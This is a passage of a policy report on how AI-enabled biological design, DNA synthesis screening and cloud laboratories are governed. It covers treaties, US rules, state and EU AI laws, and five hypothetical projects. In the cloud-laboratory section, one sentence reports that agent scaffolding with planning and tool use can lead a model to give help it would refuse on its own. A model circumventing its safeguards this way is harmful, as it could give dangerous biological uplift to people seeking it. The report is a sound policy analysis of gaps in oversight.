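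The oldest dispute over the Biological Weapons Convention is about trade. The treaty bans transfers that would help anyone make biological weapons, but also gives its parties a right to exchange materials and technology for peaceful purposes. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused export licence, while exporters, including members of the Australia Group, want to keep control of the decision. AI could widen this dispute if governments begin restricting biological models or datasets as well as equipment.

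If the talks fail, states may turn to another forum. CBW Events reports that some individual delegates have begun to discuss this, and calls the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. The protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so investigations of alleged use would fit within it. It doesn't ban their development, the stage at which AI would probably matter most.

### Resolution 1540: weapons in private hands

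The BWC was written mainly with governments in mind. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. The Council used its powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member, including those that haven't joined the BWC.

Each state must refuse to help non-state actors obtain these weapons, and must pass and enforce laws that prohibit them from obtaining them. It must also control related materials by tracking and securing them and by policing its borders and exports. "Related materials" includes technology that could be used to design a weapon, if a treaty, an international arrangement or the state's own control list covers it. A government could therefore bring a biological design tool under these duties by adding it to its list, but the resolution doesn't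 clearly require it to.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" laws but leaves the details to each country. It doesn't mention DNA synthesis, which was a much smaller industry when the resolution was adopted in 2004. A Security Council committee collects national reports and matches countries that need help with those that offer it, but it can't fine a state or inspect a laboratory. A government with no DNA screening law could therefore argue that its criminal and export laws already satisfy the resolution, and the committee could not compel it to do more.

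### The World Health Organization's framework

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in 2022. It advises governments, funders, research institutions, publishers and scientists on how to share responsibility for accidents, deliberate misuse and dual-use research.

The WHO framework would be most useful in a country with no research policy of its own. A health ministry could use it to write one, and a university could use it to decide who should review a worrying project. The framework is not binding under international law, although a funder could make parts of it a condition of a grant. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, but American institutions can still follow the guidance.

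The WHO's International Health Regulations are binding, and they require states to notify the organization quickly of outbreaks that might become international emergencies. They apply after people have fallen ill, whatever the cause, and don't require anyone to review any experiment or AI model that led to the outbreak.

### Standards that travel through contracts

Governments have to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and pass laws to implement it. A technical standard can reach another country as soon as a buyer puts it into a contract with a supplier there. The supplier may then apply it to all its customers, as with the US screening policy.

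The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, published ISO 20688-2 in 2024. The standard sets requirements for making synthetic genes, including quality control and biosecurity screening. An independent auditor can check a supplier against it, so a university buying synthetic genes doesn't have to rely only on the supplier's own assurance.

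An ISO certificate doesn't make a company an Adherent Supplier under the November 2026 US policy. That status will depend on NIST's standards, so a university with federal life-science funding should check for the American certification separately. An audit mainly shows that a company has the right procedures. It takes realistic test orders to find out whether they catch dangerous sequences.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, tries to make screening cheaper and more consistent across countries. Its Common Mechanism is free software that suppliers can use for basic sequence checks, so a small company would not have to build its own system. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies and experts have worked with IBBIS, which suggests that technical cooperation is possible without a formal agreement between governments.

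IBBIS can't force anyone to use its software, and a supplier that installs it still has to decide what to do with flagged orders.

### International work on AI models

Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI institutes in 2024. It includes CAISI and UK AISI, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint tests so that results from different countries are roughly comparable. The published exercises have concentrated on subjects such as different languages, fraud and cyberattacks. Joint work on biology is harder because the most informative tests may contain information that governments won't share even with allies. The network has no power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

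The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the science for governments. Its second edition, published in February 2026, found that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also found considerable uncertainty about how much the models raised the risk in practice. These findings give governments a common starting point, but they concern models that developers have since surpassed, and no government has to act on them.

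The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. At their 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Neither that proposal nor the group's April 2026 statement from London has legal standing, because the signatories speak only for themselves. Such statements can still help diplomats by showing which positions scientists in China and the West would defend.

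In September 2026, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. It is unclear whether biology is on the agenda, though ChinaTalk had argued before the announcement that DNA screening should be. The two governments might use the channel if somebody used a model to develop a pathogen, but they would only be sharing information after the event. The channel would not oblige either country to screen DNA orders or test models.

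### Is DNA screening the easiest subject for agreement?

ChinaTalk argues that screening DNA orders is narrow, "relatively verifiable", and in both countries' interest. It places little burden on AI developers, so neither government would have to slow its AI industry. It should also do little harm to biotechnology, since ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years.

Under an arms control treaty, a country that keeps its promise can end up weaker than one that cheats. ChinaTalk contrasts this with "demonstrated cooperation", in which each country takes steps it already wants to take and shows the other what it has done. If China screened synthetic DNA orders and the United States didn't, China would still be safer from its own criminals and careless laboratories. Neither country would need to wait for proof that the other had complied.

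Screening is probably harder to verify than "relatively verifiable" suggests. An outsider can check whether a country has a screening law and which suppliers claim to follow it, but checking whether a supplier investigates its customers properly is much harder because the evidence is in confidential files. A foreign government could place test orders, but if it did so without permission, it might appear to be trying to buy a weapon. The use of benchtop machines is even harder to check, since there may be no order to test.

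The two governments would also have to decide what suppliers should look for. A shared list of well-known pathogens would be fairly easy to agree on, but a list of dangerous functions could reveal what each country's defence scientists had learned, so either side might withhold the most important entries.

Screening would do almost nothing to stop secret state weapons programmes, because a government can make DNA in its own laboratories or order a supplier to cooperate. An agreement on screening could therefore aim only to stop private attackers. Most governments have their own reasons to do that, so cheating would be less of an obstacle.

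Screening looks like the easiest subject in this field to agree on, provided that negotiators don't insist on treaty-style verification first. Each country could require its own suppliers to screen, then let a neutral organisation send them harmless test orders and publish national pass rates. Governments would not have to open military laboratories or customer files. Other countries could still use a low pass rate to decide which suppliers to avoid.

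## Five projects taken through the rules, and where no one is responsible

Two laboratories can do the same experiment and face very different paperwork, because most of the rules depend on who pays for the work, who does it and where. The five invented projects below show how wide the range is:

1. A US university with federal life-science grants uses a biological design tool to propose changes to a virus, then plans an experiment on the result.
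2. A privately funded company trains a genome model, publishes the weights and runs no laboratory.
3. A company with annual revenue of $600 million releases a general-purpose model in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Training took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
4. A start-up with no federal money orders 300 nucleotides of DNA from a supplier without federal certification.
5. A customer abroad pays an automated laboratory in the United States to run experiments that an AI agent has planned.

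The table leaves out the criminal ban on biological weapons because nobody in these examples wants a weapon. It lists the bodies in roughly the order each project would meet them. Projects 1 and 4 are described as if certified DNA suppliers already exist, though there may be none until October 2027.

| Project | Body | Trigger | What to file | If nobody files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. University | Its review entity and DGOF contact | Application for federal life-science money | Written attestation, plus a risk-benefit analysis if the answer may be "yes" | Loss of funding, up to five years without more, and possible damages for a false claim |
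| | Funder and federal review panel | The project may be potential DGOF research | Full risk-benefit assessment and mitigation plan | No award |
| | Biosafety committee | Genetic engineering | Request for approval | Possible loss of NIH money |
| | Certified DNA supplier | DNA order | Customer's identity and purpose | No DNA; buying elsewhere puts federal funding at risk |
| | CDC or APHIS | Work with a select agent | Registration | Fines or prison |
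| 2. Genome model | Nobody | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3. General-purpose model | European Commission | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and release in the EU | Notice to the Commission, risk documents, incident reports | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover (here $18 million), whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |
| | California | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
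| | New York, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| | Illinois, from January 2027 | As in California | As in New York, with the framework and a yearly audit from 2028 | As in New York, plus $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
| 4. Start-up | DNA supplier | DNA order | Whatever the supplier asks for | The supplier may refuse the order |
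| | CDC or APHIS | The DNA counts as a select agent | Registration before delivery | Fines or prison |
| 5. Cloud laboratory | The laboratory's operator | Customer's request | Whatever the operator asks for | The operator may refuse the work |
| | CDC or APHIS | The laboratory holds a select agent | Registration, and approval of everyone with access | Fines or prison |
| | Commerce Department | Controlled material or technology goes to the customer | Export licence | Up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation |

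### The university experiment

The university team needs little more than a negative attestation until it plans to make one of its designs.

If that plan has to go through federal review, the U.S. Government's definition of a risk mitigation plan could cause trouble near the end. It says the plan must change the experiment to ensure that no DGOF research takes place, and that the plan is not a way to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research". But potential DGOF research is what the federal panel reviews and may recommend for funding. Under a literal reading, the team could get approval only by redesigning the work until it fell into neither category. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and the agencies' guidance should correct it.

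The reviewers may also learn little about where the design came from. The investigator must consider technological and informational risks, but the policy doesn't require anyone to name the AI model or report what its developer found in testing. The policy lists 13 areas of expertise for the panel, including cybersecurity and ethics but not AI, though the panel may add other fields.

### The genome model, and designs that nobody oversees

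No rule in this field requires the genome-model company to fill in a form. The company has no federal grant and plans no experiment, so the research policy doesn't apply. The AI laws cover general-purpose models, the DNA policy covers orders and equipment, and export controls mostly exempt published weights.

A federal grant would normally add little more than an attestation, so this gap would remain even if Congress extended the research policy to privately funded research.

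Developers don't seem to be closing the gap themselves by withholding riskier tools. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.5% of the biological tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The analysts found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it.

The federal part of this gap is deliberate. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens, according to Nextgov. A year later, the administration chose to monitor computer-only research without restricting it. State legislators also chose to focus on large general-purpose models. Each choice is defensible by itself, but there is no sign that anyone considered what the two choices together leave out.

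In practice, responsibility falls on whoever first turns a design into DNA. This works fairly well if the university in project 1 downloads the model but badly if the start-up in project 4 does.

### The general-purpose model, and testers who needn't talk to laboratories

The AI company deals with more governments than anyone else in these examples. Its training run was three times the state threshold and 30 times the EU's. If it released the model in November 2026, it would have duties in California and the EU immediately, and in New York and Illinois from January. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold or learning that it will.

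The company's revenue determines most of its duties in the three states but none in the EU. If revenue fell to $490 million, most of the state requirements would no longer apply to the company, although the model would be just as capable.

None of these filings has to reach anyone who reviews experiments. Suppose the company's tests show that the model is unusually good at one kind of work with viruses. The company may publish a summary without the sensitive details and tell the Commission more in private. It has no duty to tell the federal review panel, even if a university has just applied for funding to do that kind of work with the model. A university committee that sees a worrying design also has no duty to tell the model's developer or CAISI.

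Developers and committees can therefore rely on each other's checks without knowing how good those checks are. A developer may release a model partly because laboratories have their own controls, and a committee may assume that the model would have refused to help with anything truly dangerous.

This gap looks like an accident. State legislatures and the EU wrote the AI laws, federal officials wrote the research policy, and none of them needed the others' forms for its own work. The need for some secrecy is a reason to choose carefully who receives the information. The review panel must already give law enforcement, intelligence and defence agencies a chance to share information with it, and it could invite CAISI on the same terms. This might need no new law, because CAISI already tests models under voluntary agreements, but developers would probably have to agree to let it share the results.

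### The start-up, and rules that follow the money

At 300 nucleotides, the start-up's order is six times the minimum length that a certified supplier must screen. It falls outside compulsory screening only because the buyer has no federal money and the seller has chosen not to serve federally funded customers. If the start-up received a share of a university's federal grant, the same DNA would have to be screened.

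The supplier may check the order anyway, and the start-up can follow the health department's voluntary guidance. ASPR offers a companion guide with example scenarios for both customers and suppliers. But a small firm may not know that it needs advice. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) points out that start-ups often have slim organisations and may not yet have proper compliance procedures. The founders might not realise that some DNA counts as a select agent, regardless of who pays for it.

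Officials can also miss private work altogether. They discovered an illegal private laboratory in Reedley, California, largely by luck. The laboratory was storing human pathogens without proper biosafety measures.

Policymakers already know about this gap. The July 2026 policy acknowledges that only a statute can stop all privately funded DGOF research, and the open letter that GEN published in June asked legislators for mandatory DNA screening. Funding conditions were a reasonable place to start, because agencies can write them into grants without waiting for Congress. But Epstein and colleagues describe American screening practices as the product of a series of reactive steps, and the latest step still leaves out customers like this one. Congress now has to decide whether to cover them.

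### The cloud laboratory

Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions over the internet, and automated equipment carries out the work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses the term "self-driving laboratory" for a system that selects experiments, runs them and uses the results to decide what to do next. Project 5 is close to this, but the agent and the robots may belong to companies that know nothing about each other.

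The worry is that such a laboratory could supply some of the practical skill that novices lack. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which AI models directed a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. They also report that software that lets a model plan and use tools can lead it to give help it would refuse to give on its own.

The danger from cloud laboratories is easy to exaggerate. Brockmann and colleagues expect that a cloud laboratory would, in most cases, help with only certain steps of a weapons programme. They also found that the number of facilities appears limited. The first opened in the United States and Britain, followed by others in China, Canada and Singapore. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, rejects a much higher count.

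The rules fit these laboratories badly because they are mostly written for experiments that one institution designs, runs and is responsible for. The research policy puts its first duties on a principal investigator, and in project 5 it is hard to say who that would be. The policy applies to the laboratory only if it takes federal life-science money. Some of these laboratories may, since Carnegie Mellon University set up the first one based at a university. A university with federal grants would have to report an outside customer's DGOF or potential DGOF research, but only once a year, so a dangerous experiment could be over long before anyone in government heard of it.

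The select agent rules are stricter, but it is unclear how they apply to a remote customer who can make a robot handle a listed pathogen but could never carry it away. If that counts as "access," the Justice Department would have to vet a person in another country.

Export controls could apply to the results as well as to samples. If the customer plans to keep the results secret, the exclusion for fundamental research probably won't exempt them. Brockmann and colleagues say it is unclear how export controls apply to some digital services. They add that limited screening may not deter a determined customer who can hide their identity and purpose.

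In Britain, the same laboratory would have to involve HSE, the safety regulator, before making a dangerous modified virus. The American gap probably began by accident, because officials wrote many of the rules before cloud laboratories existed. That explanation is becoming less convincing now that the Treasury's proposed investment rule names cloud laboratories, though that rule covers American investment abroad, not foreign customers of American laboratories.

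The forum post suggests that operators should screen the DNA and protocols for each experiment and verify customers' identities. National standards would stop a customer from moving to a less careful laboratory. Checking protocols would also protect staff who work around the machines. But the same protocol steps may serve a vaccine study or a dangerous experiment, so customer checks are probably the better place to start. With so few laboratories to regulate, the government could introduce a rule now at fairly low cost.

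King also wants AI systems that do science to keep complete records of how they reach their results. For project 5, the record should show which steps the agent chose and which a person approved.

### Different definitions of harm

The authorities in these examples also define serious harm differently. An engineered crop disease that made nobody ill but cost farmers $2 billion in lost exports could count under the July 2026 policy, might not count under the state AI laws, and would fall under the select agent program only if the pathogen was on its list. A leak that seriously injured 40 people would fall below the states' threshold for injuries but could still count under the research policy and the EU's AI Act.

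Most of these differences are deliberate, and many are sensible. A state that can fine a company needs a number a court can apply, while a funder deciding how to spend public money can use a broader test. A single definition would probably be too vague for prosecutors or too narrow for funders.

Mistakes are likely when people apply a conclusion reached under one set of rules to another. If a developer reports that its model poses no "catastrophic risk", a laboratory committee might take this to mean that related experiments could have no "significant negative societal consequences". A short official guide comparing the terms would prevent most such mistakes, but no agency appears to have published one.

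### A single agency

The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* makes the fullest case for a consolidated body. It argues that agencies tend to notice only the problems their existing tools can address. An export-control office may overlook a risk that involves no export, and a scientist who isn't using a select agent may assume security is someone else's concern. When a new problem appears, the president's staff have no single agency to assign it to.

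The federation wants a body that could oversee private research, cloud laboratories and AI-enabled design, and test new kinds of rules before applying them widely. This body would be responsible for projects 2 and 5. In 2025, a national commission on biotechnology, whose eleven members included four sitting members of Congress, unanimously recommended consolidating these functions.

Supporters disagree about what the agency should be like. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, says it must be separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes life-science research. The new federal review panel would not meet this requirement, because the funding agencies set it up. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) wants the agency to also be an "innovation hub" that builds safety into research and manufacturing.

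Some claims for an agency go too far. The federation asserts that an agency would have introduced DNA screening within 18 months, whereas basic oversight took two decades. Nobody can test this, and the agency would have faced the same companies and the same Congress. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Memo to Trump* (2025) promises savings from removing duplicate work. This is plausible for training and certification, but an agency that also supervised private companies, cloud laboratories and design tools would have much more to do than existing agencies do now, so it would probably cost more overall.

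*Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* (Gillum, 2025) criticises rules that focus on federally funded projects at the proposal stage, and calls for flexible oversight throughout a project. The July 2026 policy partly does this by requiring scientists to keep reassessing their work after they receive funding. It does much less about private projects. Universities with federal grants must report privately funded DGOF research, but a company without such grants has no duties under the policy. Merging agencies wouldn't change that unless Congress also gave the new body wider powers over private research.

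In *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, a collection of replies to Gillum in Issues in Science and Technology, a programme director at the National Academies points out that the government set up the NSABB to be the kind of body Gillum wants. The board now has a handful of members and only an advisory role. Its history is more a reason to avoid creating a weak agency than a reason not to create one.

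### A review of existing authorities

U.S. Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (S. 4363) on 21 April 2026. The bill would have officials study the existing system before anyone changes it. It would add an analysis of engineering biology to the government's biodefence threat assessment, which officials update every two years.

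The analysis would have to identify "gaps, deficiencies, redundancies, and ambiguities" in the relevant powers and regulations. Officials would then recommend changes, with detailed legislative proposals and a cost estimate. They would have to consult people from industry, universities and civil society, including life-science researchers who had received no federal grant or contract for five years. Federal officials might otherwise never meet such researchers, who include people like the founders of the start-up in project 4.

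The best argument for the bill is that a badly planned merger could preserve the old gaps inside a new agency. The study would cover the misuse of "methods, tools, or information" as well as materials, so officials could examine project 2 even though the company makes nothing physical. But the bill defines its subject as risks from engineering biology, so it might miss a general-purpose model that helps someone grow an unmodified pathogen.

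S. 4363 would create no regulator, and nobody would have to act on the study's recommendations. The study would also have to wait for the first update of the threat assessment after the bill became law. Congress doesn't need to wait for the study to deal with private DNA orders, where the gap is already clear. The study would be more useful for harder questions, such as which duties overlap and what a new regulator would cost. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it, but the Congressional Research Service lists it among the approaches the next Congress could consider.

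### Coordination by the White House

The White House already does much of the coordinating. Under the July 2026 policy, the Executive Office of the President leads a group that aligns the agencies' plans, and it must approve every plan. S. 3741, the Senate's DNA screening bill, would give the White House 90 days to assess biosecurity oversight, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Officials would clarify who does what, listen to practitioners and look for missing resources.

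This is the quickest option because the president can instruct several departments at once, without creating a new agency or waiting for a law. The White House could ask for an AI specialist on the review panel, tell CAISI to share what it can with the panel, and publish a guide to the different definitions of harm.

But it can't use coordination to impose new duties on the start-up in project 4 or on a privately funded cloud laboratory. It also missed all three main deadlines in the 2025 executive order, and a new president can change direction. In the replies to Gillum, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute warns that four-year policy cycles can't build the expertise that biosecurity needs.

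### Leaving authority divided

The best argument for keeping the authorities separate is that they do different jobs. Judging whether a laboratory can contain a cattle disease takes different knowledge from judging an export licence or testing a language model. A merger could also take years, and officials would spend much of that time reorganising just as universities were learning the 2026 policies. Separate authorities may also catch what others miss, while a single agency that lost its budget or came under political pressure could fail at all of these jobs at once.

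Some of the most useful warnings come from people outside the regulatory agencies. A former FBI agent who replied to Gillum recalls that the earliest signs of trouble came from scientists, such as a graduate student who noticed an unexpected pattern. In another reply, a bioethicist at the University of Texas Medical Branch argues that the 2025 executive order risks ignoring the work of local biosafety committees. These are good reasons to keep scientists and local committees involved, but a national agency could also involve them.

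Britain divides authority among HSE, the Home Office and research funders, but its safety laws apply to private laboratories as well as publicly funded ones. Congress could do the same by giving CDC and APHIS power over high-risk private experiments, including those in cloud laboratories, and giving the Commerce Department power over all DNA suppliers. That would cover projects 4 and 5 without a new agency.

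It would not cover project 2, because no existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee design done only on computers. CAISI has expertise in AI models but no power to regulate them. NIH knows the biology, but it funds much of the research it would have to judge. The argument for a new body is strongest here, though that body could be much smaller than the single agency its supporters want.
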